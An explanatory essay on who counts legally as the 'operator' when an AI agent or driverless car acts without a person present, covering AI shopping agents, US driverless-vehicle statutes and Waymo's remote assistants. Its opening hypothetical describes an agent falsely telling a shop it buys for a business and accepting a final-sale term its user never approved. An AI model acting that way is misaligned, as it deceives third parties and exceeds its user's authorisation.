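# Who Counts as the Operator When an AI Agent Acts Remotely for Someone

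## What it means to be the operator of something that acts without you

In ordinary speech, the operator of a machine is the person who works it. Laws on driving, flying, computer use and trade give that person duties, and legislators wrote many of those laws assuming that someone sits at the controls. Software has weakened that assumption for decades, and AI agents weaken it further. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. When such a program does damage or makes a deal, a court still has to identify the operator, who may have been far away, busy or asleep. Each branch of law does this in its own way, so "operator" has no single legal meaning. It refers to whoever a given law treats as performing the action.

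Suppose a person types "buy a printer for my home office, under £200" into an AI agent and goes to bed. During the night, the agent logs in to a shop with the person's account and tells the shop's chat assistant that the buyer runs a business. The agent gets a trade discount on condition that the sale is final, and pays £180. Two days later, a driverless van delivers a printer that prints only shipping labels.

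Existing products can already do parts of this errand. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay merchants for a user. In November 2026, a human still had to approve every purchase. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, expects this safeguard to be removed and thinks it should be, because an agent that needs approval each time only speeds up checkout.

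### Who bought the printer?

There are four candidates for the operator. The user gave the instruction. The deployer, the firm that set up the shopping service and offered it to the public, decided which shops the agent could reach and whether it would ask before paying. The developer built the AI model and may also run it on its own servers. The software, in the everyday sense, did the shopping. Somebody who installs an agent on a home computer is both user and deployer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deal with several people at once, gives a similar list (owner, triggering user, deploying organisation, the agent itself, the makers of the framework it runs on) and does not choose among them.

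The software itself cannot be sued. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that nobody can hold an AI agent legally responsible under existing US law. In English law, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot owe duties, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That article describes a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers. The word "agent" is misleading here because a legal agent is a person who acts for another with that other's consent and under their control, and a person can be sued. US electronic-transactions statutes use the term "electronic agent" for a program, but this does not make the program a person.

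That leaves three candidates, and the question of which one is the operator takes a different form in each area of law. In traffic law, it is who drove the van. In computer misuse law, it is who accessed the shop's website, and in contract law, who agreed that the sale was final. For the remark about running a business, the question is who spoke. A judge could decide that the user agreed to the sale without deciding that the user accessed the site. The user clearly did not drive the van, which has its own deployer and developer.

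People without legal training also divide responsibility among several parties. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants read about harms involving an AI and judged who had caused them. Adding a developer to the story lowered ratings for the human user, significantly in one version and less in another, while judgments of the AI hardly changed. Participants still held developers causally responsible even when they gave the AI a leading causal role. The user's share of the blame therefore depends partly on who else is in the story. A court has the same problem whenever only one of the possible operators is before it.

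### Whose action, and whose bill

Attribution means deciding whose action something was. Liability is the duty to pay, or to accept punishment, for the action or its results. People confuse the two because the person an action is attributed to is usually also liable for it.

In the printer case, deciding whose order it was does not decide who bears the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of law and technology, takes the view that an agent's order binds whoever deployed it, if the agent was that party's instrument and stayed within its scope. If a court applied the same reasoning to the user, the order would be the user's and the shop would have a valid sale. The user would still have £180 worth of the wrong machine, and whether the deployer or the developer owed the user anything for it would be a separate question. Wagman gives the example of a family holiday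 for which the agent keeps to the $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend, and calls such purchases "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The loss could fall on the user who gave an ambiguous instruction or the provider whose model misread it. It could also fall on the merchant whose own agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, or even the payment provider, which nobody would say booked the flights. No rule yet decides which of them bears it.

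Better records help with attribution but little else. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps signed records of what a user asked for and approved, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help once the agent has bought something its user did not approve. A bank may also see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

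A person can also be liable for an act that is not attributed to them. Chicago began installing cameras at traffic lights in 2003, and when a car runs a red light, the city fines its owner $90 without claiming that the owner was driving. Owners can defend themselves by proving that the car had been stolen or that they had sold it, but not by proving that a friend was driving.

### Fictions and presumptions

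A legislature could also have reached Chicago's result by declaring that the owner "shall be deemed to have driven". That would be a legal fiction, a statement the law treats as true for a stated purpose although it is known to be false or may be false. The standard account is by the American legal scholar Lon Fuller, from the early 1930s. According to Knauer in *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, Fuller's definition covers statements that somebody makes while at least partly aware that they are false, and false statements that people recognise as useful. Fuller thought a fiction was dangerous only when somebody believed it.

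In the stock example, from England, theft of goods worth 40 shillings or more carried the death penalty, so judges began valuing stolen goods at 39 shillings, though everyone in the courtroom knew the figure was false. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) recounts that they did this even when a thief had taken ten pounds (200 shillings).

A presumption, by contrast, is a conclusion that a court accepts until somebody disproves it, like the presumption that a husband is the father of his wife's child. Del Mar, in *Recovering legal fictions*, notes that a presumption, unlike a fiction, can be said to involve a stance on what probably happened. If a court presumes that the printer order from the user's account came from the user, the user can rebut this with evidence that a thief had the password. If a statute deems the user to have clicked "buy", proof that the user was asleep makes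 no difference, because everyone already knew the user didn't click. Some rules look like presumptions but allow no rebuttal, such as the old rule that a child under seven cannot commit a crime. *Definitions of Presumptions and Inferences* treats these as ordinary rules of law under a confusing name.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to use the word "fiction". Knauer prefers a narrow meaning and doubts that a statutory scheme is false merely because a legislature created it. On that view, a statute can define "operator" to include an absent owner without being a fiction. Fuller doubted that a judge who can state a new rule plainly ever needs a fiction. Chicago's ordinance meets that standard because it only specifies who pays. Language that deems someone the operator, by contrast, may lead readers to believe that person really was in charge. That risk grows as software becomes more independent.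 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that attributing a programmer's intention to an algorithm is a fiction that becomes more strained the further the system departs from what its developer or deployer had in mind.

### Why name somebody who was asleep?

Justice Frank Murphy of the US Supreme Court objected to such rules in 1943, when the Court upheld the conviction of Dotterweich, the president and general manager of a company that repacked drugs under its own label. The company had shipped some drugs that were adulterated or misbranded, but Murphy, dissenting, saw no evidence that Dotterweich knew of the shipments. He wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not lightly impute it to someone with no consciousness of wrongdoing. Someone whose printer agent acted while they were asleep could make much the same objection.

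One argument for holding absent operators responsible is that someone has to bear the harm. In *United States v. Dotterweich*, Frankfurter (1943) conceded for the majority that the statute could cause hardship, but wrote that Congress had chosen to place it on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". Similarly, if a driverless van hits a pedestrian and the law excuses everyone who was absent, the pedestrian bears the whole loss despite having had no say in how the van was used.

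Victims also need a defendant they can find. In *Idris v. City of Chicago, Ill* (Easterbrook, 2009), a federal appeals court upheld the red-light ordinance, reasoning that a camera reliably shows which car ran the light but is much less likely to show who was driving. If owners can escape liability by naming someone else, they will point to friends or children, and the city will hardly ever be able to prove otherwise. A shop that deals with an AI agent is in a similar position, because it has an account and a card number but can't see who or what was behind them.

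People also take more care in advance when they know they will have to pay. Easterbrook compares car owners to taxpayers, who can face a penalty for a false return even when their accountant made the error, and who therefore choose accountants more carefully. Owners who expect a fine will think before lending the car, and can make the driver pay them back. Wagman wants a similar rule for AI agents, with the loss falling on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they shifted certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. A loss can also be priced and insured when it is clear who will bear it, which matters to a household that could not absorb a large one.

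These are good reasons, and I think they answer most of the complaint where the stake is money, but some carry more weight than others. Being easy to find and able to pay cannot be enough on its own, since that would also justify billing a rich neighbour. Unlike the neighbour, the owner or the user could have done something beforehand. The Privy Council, then Singapore's final court of appeal, made this a limit on criminal liability in *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962). A minister had signed an order banning Lim from Singapore, and a magistrate convicted him of remaining there, although there was no evidence that anyone had told him of the order. The judges quashed the conviction. They held that for strict liability to make sense, "there must be something he can do, directly or indirectly" to see that people keep the rule, and that otherwise the law merely finds "a luckless victim".

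Easterbrook and Murphy disagree less than they seem to, partly because the penalties they considered differed in severity. Easterbrook was deciding whether a $90 fine was rational enough to be constitutional, which is an easy test to pass, and he admitted that some owners have no real control, such as a parent in California whose child has the car at college in Chicago. Murphy objected to the stigma of a criminal conviction, but accepted that it might be proper to make Dotterweich answer to the company and its stockholders for mismanagement.

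### Before the act and during it

Control beforehand is the power to choose, configure, limit or not start a system. The ability to intervene is the power to notice, judge and stop or correct an action before the harm is done. At eleven o'clock, the printer's buyer could choose a different agent, give it a list of approved shops, or tell it never to accept a final sale without asking. By one in the morning, the buyer had no ability to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a deployer who can "configure, constrain and terminate" an agent probably has control of it, but that phrase mixes the two powers. Configuring and constraining happen in advance, while terminating is an intervention, which works only if somebody is awake to do it.

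Courts have already considered when someone is responsible for a violation they did not personally carry out. *United States v. Park* (Burger, 1975) concerned the head of a food chain with about 36,000 employees, whom a jury had convicted over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. The government had to show that Park had authority "either to prevent in the first instance, or promptly to correct" the violation, and that he failed to do so. He could defend himself by showing that he was powerless, but he was not. The Food and Drug Administration had written to him in January 1972, and inspectors still found rodent-contaminated food that March.

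Two months is ample time to act on a letter. An AI agent may leave minutes, so a useful test of whether somebody could have intervened has to count time. The person must learn of the action, be able to judge it and have a working means of stopping it, all soon enough to matter:

**time to notice + time to judge + time for the command to take effect < time until the harm cannot be undone**

The time to notice and the limit on the right-hand side both start at the moment of the action. The person must notice before judging and judge before sending a command, so the three times on the left-hand side add up. No statute contains the test in this form, but it lets us compare cases from very different branches of law. In the printer example, with invented numbers, the agent orders at 1:00 and the shop allows cancellation until it hands the parcel to a courier at 5:00, 240 minutes later. The buyer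 wakes at 7:00 and needs five minutes to read the confirmation and see that this is a label printer. A cancellation takes two more minutes to go through.

| Situation | Notice | Judge | Command | Total | Limit | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer asleep until 7:00 | 360 min | 5 min | 2 min | 367 min | 240 min | No |
| Buyer awake, phone alert | 3 min | 5 min | 2 min | 10 min | 240 min | Yes |
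| Buyer asleep, shop accepts cancellation until 9:00 | 360 min | 5 min | 2 min | 367 min | 480 min | Yes |

The buyer behaves the same way in the first and last rows, and only the shop's deadline differs. An ordinary right of return would make the deadline later still, but the agent accepted a final-sale condition that removed that right. If the agent had placed twenty orders at ten-minute intervals, each would have its own deadline, and a buyer too late to stop the first might still stop the last.

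Any term on the left can also be infinite. Lim's time to notice was infinite because nobody published the order or served it on him. The time to judge is infinite if the confirmation shows only "printer", and the time for the command is infinite if the stop button does nothing. With an approval step like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, the person notices and judges before any money moves. That protects a buyer who reads the request but does little for one who taps "yes" out of habit.

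Much of this is outside the user's control. The shop sets the deadline, the deployer decides whether to send an alert, and the developer may determine whether the user can see what the agent is doing. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's failure to step in cannot count as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, if the developer's design prevented the user from observing what a sub-agent (a helper program that the main agent starts) was doing. In that case, the design made the user's failure foreseeable.

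## Driverless-car statutes that name an absent operator

Legislators wrote traffic codes for drivers, who must hold a licence, stop at red lights and stay at the scene of a crash. Officers ticket the person behind the wheel for violations. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Driver" defined* (2025) gives the state's ordinary definition of a driver as "every person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". No one fits that definition while an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving, is engaged. Engineers sort these systems into levels. A Level 3 system needs someone on board who is ready to take over. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help but drives only in the conditions its designers intended, and a Level 5 system drives anywhere.

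Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi during a drink-driving operation after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* reports that the officers wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and told the company about a "glitch".

Older state definitions of drivers and operators tend to be so broad that a driverless car's occupant, owner and manufacturer might all face enforcement, according to the comments in the *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model statutes for US states, wrote the act. Under the older definitions, a police officer has several possible suspects but no rule for choosing among them.

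State legislators have written several statutes that name an absent operator. To compare them, suppose that an empty car runs a red light in front of a police officer while its driving system is on. It might be a private car whose owner sent it home from the airport and is now asleep on a plane. In that case, a separate company, the developer, built the driving system and updates it. Or it might be a robotaxi, in which case one company built the system, owns the car and sent it out.

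### Texas before and after 2025

Texas legislators named an absent operator in 2017. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2024), which has since changed, the owner of the driving system was "considered the operator" while the system was driving, "regardless of whether the person is physically present in the vehicle". This applied only to judging compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws. Another clause treated the system as licensed, so nobody broke the rule against driving without a licence.

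Under this rule, the operator of a robotaxi is clearly the company. A privately owned car is harder because the rule named the owner of the system, not the owner of the car. If a carmaker sold a car but kept ownership of its software, the carmaker would get the ticket. The law's definition of "owner" did not help much, since legislators had borrowed it from vehicle registration rules, which fit a car better than a program.

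The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced this wording on 1 September 2025. Under the current text, set out in the Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators* (2026), a driving system that is switched on "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law. The vehicle's owner "shall be issued any citation", unless the vehicle runs under a state authorisation, in which case the authorisation holder receives it. Companies have needed an authorisation since 28 May 2026 to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Cars for personal use are exempt, so their owners receive any citations.

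The amendment removed a fiction, since the software does the driving and is the operator in the everyday sense. The law then specifies who gets the ticket, much as Chicago's red-light ordinance does. It is less clear about whether that person has committed an offence. An owner could argue that the operator ran the light, that the operator is a machine, and that a ticket for someone else's violation does not prove the owner's guilt. A judge would probably reject this argument because it makes the citation clause pointless, but legislators could have ruled it out in a few words.

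Texas officials also use "operator" in another sense. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), a handout for police, describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage". A handout cannot change a statute, and this one mainly concerns companies' duty to hold an authorisation. But the act itself has the same double use. It makes it a misdemeanour for a person to "operate" a driverless vehicle commercially without authorisation, with each day a separate offence. The offence makes sense only if the company, and not just the software, is operating the vehicle.

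### South Dakota's imputed violations

The South Dakota Codified Laws' *Automated driving system* (2024) treats the system as "the driver and operator" for judging compliance with traffic law, and the system is also licensed to drive. Its violations are still "imputed to the owner of the vehicle", whom the state may charge and convict. A private owner therefore cannot defend a red-light charge by arguing that the software was driving.

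Justice Murphy objected to imputed guilt of this kind in *Dotterweich*, and his objection is stronger for private cars than for robotaxis. A company can treat an occasional traffic conviction as a normal part of doing business, but a sleeping owner would be convicted of an error made by software they could not inspect or change.

### Companies that volunteer to be the driver

Under the Uniform Law Commission's model act, a state may register an automated vehicle only if a company has voluntarily declared itself the vehicle's "automated-driving provider". The company must have played a substantial part in developing a driving system, have filed a safety report on one with the federal road-safety agency, or be on that agency's register of manufacturers. It must also state under penalty of perjury that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities and that sufficient evidence shows its cars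 can obey the rules of the road. Once the state has recognised the declaration and the company has designated a particular car, the company is that car's "exclusive driver" whenever the system is driving.

A provider must take reasonable steps to comply with traffic law. This standard is deliberately loose, so that a company does not break the law merely by selling a car capable of crossing a double yellow line. When a violation actually happens, the provider is responsible even if it took reasonable steps, such as testing the car well, and it gets the ticket even if the car is privately owned. The Uniform Law Commission's drafters describe automated driving as driving "not by individuals or even computers but by companies".

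Much of Murphy's objection fails because companies choose to become providers. They get customers in return, since few people would buy a car they could not legally use. The risk for private owners is that the provider dissolves or withdraws. The car then loses its legal driver, and the state may refuse to register it for automated driving.

ATPRC (2021), a transport policy centre at the University of Alabama, explains that this is a model and binds nobody until a state adopts it. By 2021, 38 states and the District of Columbia had statutes or executive orders on autonomous vehicles, and these laws and orders differed widely.

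### Whoever set the car going

Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, when the system is driving, the driver is the person who "causes" it to engage. For fully autonomous cars, a natural person (a human being rather than a company) counts only if they own the car. A passenger who taps a button to start a robotaxi ride is therefore not the driver, but the robotaxi company is if it engaged the system. An owner who sends their private car home is its driver.

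Read literally, this section can leave a car with no legal driver. Suppose the private owner's friend had borrowed the car and sent it home. The friend engaged the system but does not own the car, and the owner did not engage the system. No one is the driver under this section, unless a court reads "causes" broadly enough to cover the owner who lent the car or the company that built it. Another provision, *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 482A.200* (2026), deems the system to perform any physical acts that the law would require of a human driver, but it does not identify anyone to ticket.

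It can also be hard to identify who engaged a fleet car, since a program may decide which car goes where. The Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026), in force since May, addresses this by defining "dispatch" to include software that sends out many cars over a whole day, even if several parties share the work. The definitions do not establish who receives a traffic ticket.

### California's notice without a fine

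*Section 38750* of the California Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That definition arguably made Waymo the operator in San Bruno, but it gave the officers no procedure for citing a company. In 2024, legislators created one, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which goes to the manufacturer. Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

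At 3 a.m., the officer may tell the company's remote staff that a notice is coming, and then leaves it with the registration and insurance papers in the empty car. The manufacturer, meaning the company that built the car with the technology or installed it later, has 72 hours to send the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. The notice for the private car also goes to the manufacturer, not to the sleeping owner. Groveman, an official, explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

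A notice has no specified penalty, however, and it is unclear what the Department of Motor Vehicles may do about one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Under the California Vehicle Code's *VEH § 38752* (2025), a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

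Police need not send the department a copy, so the department relies on manufacturers to report their own violations. Manufacturers that fail to report risk losing their permits. This reliance is awkward because California withdrew a permit from Cruise, another robotaxi company, over its account of an October 2023 crash. According to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise allegedly paused the video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

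### Who could have prevented the violation?

No one named as the operator under these rules could realistically have stopped the car at the light. A car doing 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet a second, so if it fails to brake 130 feet from the stop line, someone has about three seconds to notice, decide what to do and send a command before it crosses. The private owner is asleep. A robotaxi company has staff awake, but California allows them 30 seconds just to pick up an emergency call from police or firefighters. Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from its cars, and a car that has misread a red light as green does not send one.

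Control beforehand varies much more, at least for the private car:

| Rule | Who answers for the private car | What they could have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2017 to 2025 | Owner of the driving system, perhaps the developer | Developer: test and correct the software. Car owner: keep the car at home |
| Texas, since September 2025 | Car owner | Choose a different car, maintain it, keep it at home |
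| South Dakota | Car owner | The same |
| Uniform act | Automated-driving provider | Test and correct the software, limit where and when it drives |
| Nevada | Car owner who sent it out | Choose a different car, maintain it, keep it at home |
| California | Manufacturer, with no fine | Test and correct the software, limit where and when it drives |

Under every rule, a robotaxi's operator is the same company, which has all of these powers. A private owner can leave the car in the garage but cannot change how it responds to traffic lights. That limited power is probably enough to satisfy the Privy Council's requirement in *Lim Chin Aik* that there be something the person can do. Owners who expect tickets also have a reason to buy safer cars, just as Easterbrook's taxpayers have a reason to choose better accountants.

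Still, if the fault is in the software, the developer can correct it in every car at once, so ticketing the developer will prevent more violations than ticketing a single owner. Wagman's principle of placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply therefore supports the uniform act here. If the car ran the light because its owner had ignored a warning about a broken camera, the same principle would place the loss on the owner. The provider would still get the ticket under the uniform act, although the act separately forbids anyone to operate an automated vehicle that is not properly maintained.

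### Is there anyone left to punish?

One objection to calling a machine the operator is that it leaves nobody to punish. Software cannot pay a fine or go to prison. If a statute treats every driving system as licensed, a judge also has no individual licence to take away.

For traffic tickets, Texas and South Dakota have mostly met this objection by naming an owner or a company alongside the machine. But Texas leaves a gap, because the clause that makes the system the operator applies to Levels 3 to 5, while the citation clause applies only to vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. If a Level 3 car runs a red light while the person on board is reading a newspaper, the software is the operator, and the section does not specify who gets the ticket.

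The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what a ticket achieves. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence, but a company can keep paying. Parking fines are a useful test because a city can collect them without knowing who was driving. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and paid $957,008, or about $115 each. It received 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the next six and a half months, so the monthly rate rose by about 80 per cent. A larger fleet may explain the rise, but the fines evidently did not prevent it. Nevada can fine companies up to $2,500 for breaking its rules on autonomous vehicles, according to a bill digest from the Nevada Legislature, but that is also a small sum for a company with a large fleet.

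Restricting a company's permit is a stronger sanction than ticketing its cars, and losing California's freeways probably matters more to Waymo than several thousand parking tickets. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's DMV issued the order in November, after what the company described as encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations, an imminent hazard is a condition substantially likely to lead to severe injury unless the department acts before it has finished investigating. Until April 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also shrink a fleet, restrict its roads or hours, or require a test driver on board.

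Texas has a higher threshold. Its department may restrict an authorisation on safety grounds only if the vehicle is in an unsafe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department must first give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem. A single red light on an empty street would probably not qualify. The owner of the private car has no authorisation for the department to restrict.

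### What "solely for the purpose of" leaves to crash lawsuits

If the empty car runs the light and hits a cyclist, the person who pays damages might not be the person who pays the fine. Texas's 2017 wording made the owner of the driving system the operator "solely for the purpose of" judging compliance with traffic law, so the cyclist's lawyer could not use that section to prove that the owner had been driving. The court would have to decide under ordinary law whether somebody was careless in building, maintaining or sending out the car, or whether the car was a defective product.

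This limit is sensible. A rough choice of operator is acceptable for a traffic fine, because the point is to have someone to send it to. The word "solely" keeps that choice from also determining who pays for a serious injury.

House Bill 5117, a 2025 Texas bill, would have made the manufacturer of the driving system the operator solely for determining liability after a collision. If it had passed alongside the 2017 rule, Texas could have had one operator for traffic tickets and another for crash lawsuits. The manufacturer would not have had to pay automatically. Operator status would have attributed the driving to the manufacturer, but the cyclist would presumably still have had to prove fault, and running a red light is good evidence of that.

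The act that did pass, S.B. 2807, has no such clause, and it replaced "solely for" with "including for". "Including" normally introduces an example, so the software may now also be the operator in a crash lawsuit. A private owner could argue that the software was driving, and the citation clause would not help the cyclist because it covers tickets, not damages. Texas courts will have to decide how far the new wording reaches. Until they do, the worry about having nobody to hold responsible is most serious here.

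Even on the wide reading, the cyclist could sue the developer over a defective product or the owner over neglected repairs, because neither claim depends on who was operating the car. The vehicle must have liability insurance or self-insurance, but an insurer normally pays only if someone it covers is liable. Proving a defect in driving software takes expert witnesses and the company's records, and is much harder than proving that a human driver ran a red light.

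The Texas act also places the usual duties after a collision on "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver. A car can transmit its location and insurance details, but if it doesn't, a cyclist it has hit cannot sue the car.

The uniform act is clearer on crashes. It makes the provider the driver under the vehicle code and preserves victims' remedies under other laws. Each provider must also irrevocably appoint the state agency to receive legal papers in any lawsuit arising from its cars' automated driving. The cyclist would still have to prove the case, but could start it without searching for a company's address.

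## Waymo's remote assistants, who influence the car but are not its driver

The statutes that name an absent operator do not name the remote assistants in a robotaxi company's operations centres, who respond to requests from its cars on the road. Unlike a sleeping owner, these assistants are on duty and their responses can change what the car does next, but Waymo maintains that they do not drive.

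Much of what the public knows about the remote assistants' work comes from replies to questions that Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent to seven companies in February 2026. His office published the replies in one file. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), written for the driverless-truck company Aurora, comes first, and the file also includes a ten-page letter from Waymo dated 17 February.

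### From the car's question to the assistant's answer

According to Waymo's letter, assistants do not watch the cars. The driving system sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even though it could confidently carry on without help. The question goes to an assistant who is free and certified for that kind of request. Questions range from simple ones, such as whether the car is clean, to hard ones, such as how to get around an obstacle.

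While waiting for a reply, the software keeps driving, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it solves the problem before the assistant answers. Otherwise, the assistant's reply is one more piece of information, which the software can follow, delay acting on or reject. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The average exchange takes "a matter of seconds" from question to reply. After replying, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another vehicle.

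In remote driving, by contrast, someone in an office steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link, so any delay or lapse of attention directly affects how the car moves. Tesla told Markey in March that its staff can do this as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to fetch it. A person driving remotely in this way would seem to be in "actual physical control" of the vehicle, which is Nevada's ordinary test for a driver.

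One Waymo tool comes close to letting a person drive the car remotely. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

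Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Roughly half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines.

The fleet has grown since then. A May recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), and Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) put the total at 4,000 to 4,500 in October. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, there would be 57 to 64 cars per assistant, but the company said it would adjust staffing as its cars' needs changed, so the real ratio may be quite different. Waymo treats the ratio as confidential in its letter, although it can be calculated from two numbers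 the company has published. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives also declined to give the ratio to San Francisco's supervisors, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

The ratio is a poor guide to workload because no assistant is watching 43 cars. Workload depends on how often the cars need an answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (31 March 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose that figure. Waymo argued that it would help competitors and reveals little about the software, since most requests resolve themselves.

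The staffing figures don't show how often the assistants answer the cars. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took ten seconds (an invented figure), 70 people working without a pause could give about 25,000 answers an hour, or roughly one per mile, but the true rate could be anywhere below that.

The companies were more forthcoming about delay, meaning the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. These are the figures that Markey's office collected, with a dash where its report has none:

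| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much for remote assistance.

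### Emergencies and waiting cars

Suppose a Waymo car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, when something steps into its path, and the car depends on an assistant in the Philippines to tell it to brake. The signal takes 250 milliseconds to reach the assistant, and the reply takes another 250 milliseconds. If the assistant needs two seconds to look and decide, the car travels about 28 metres before it begins to slow down.

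An assistant in Michigan, with a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds, would cut that to between 25 and 26 metres. The longer delay from the Philippine centres, which is one reason Markey's office objects to them, adds about two metres. The car travels 22 metres in the two seconds the assistant takes to respond, so an assistant could not help here from any location.

Two seconds is also a generous assumption. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, says he thinks a remote person called into a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers half a kilometre in 45 seconds. Because nobody is monitoring the car, the first term in the timing test, the time to notice a problem, has no upper limit unless the software sends a question.

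Waymo says in its letter that the car's requests to remote assistants are not meant to help with collision avoidance, which the car handles alone. That fits a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The remote assistant became involved only after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

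This arithmetic doesn't apply to a car that has stopped and is waiting for an answer. If it is standing somewhere safe, an extra half-second doesn't matter, and an assistant could take twenty seconds over a hard question. The time limit in the test then depends on how long the car can stand there without causing trouble.

Remote assistants can fall seriously behind when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests that created a backlog and slowed replies. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times,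 and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. With 70 assistants, the number Waymo gave two months later, each would have had about 21 stalled cars to deal with. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

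The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

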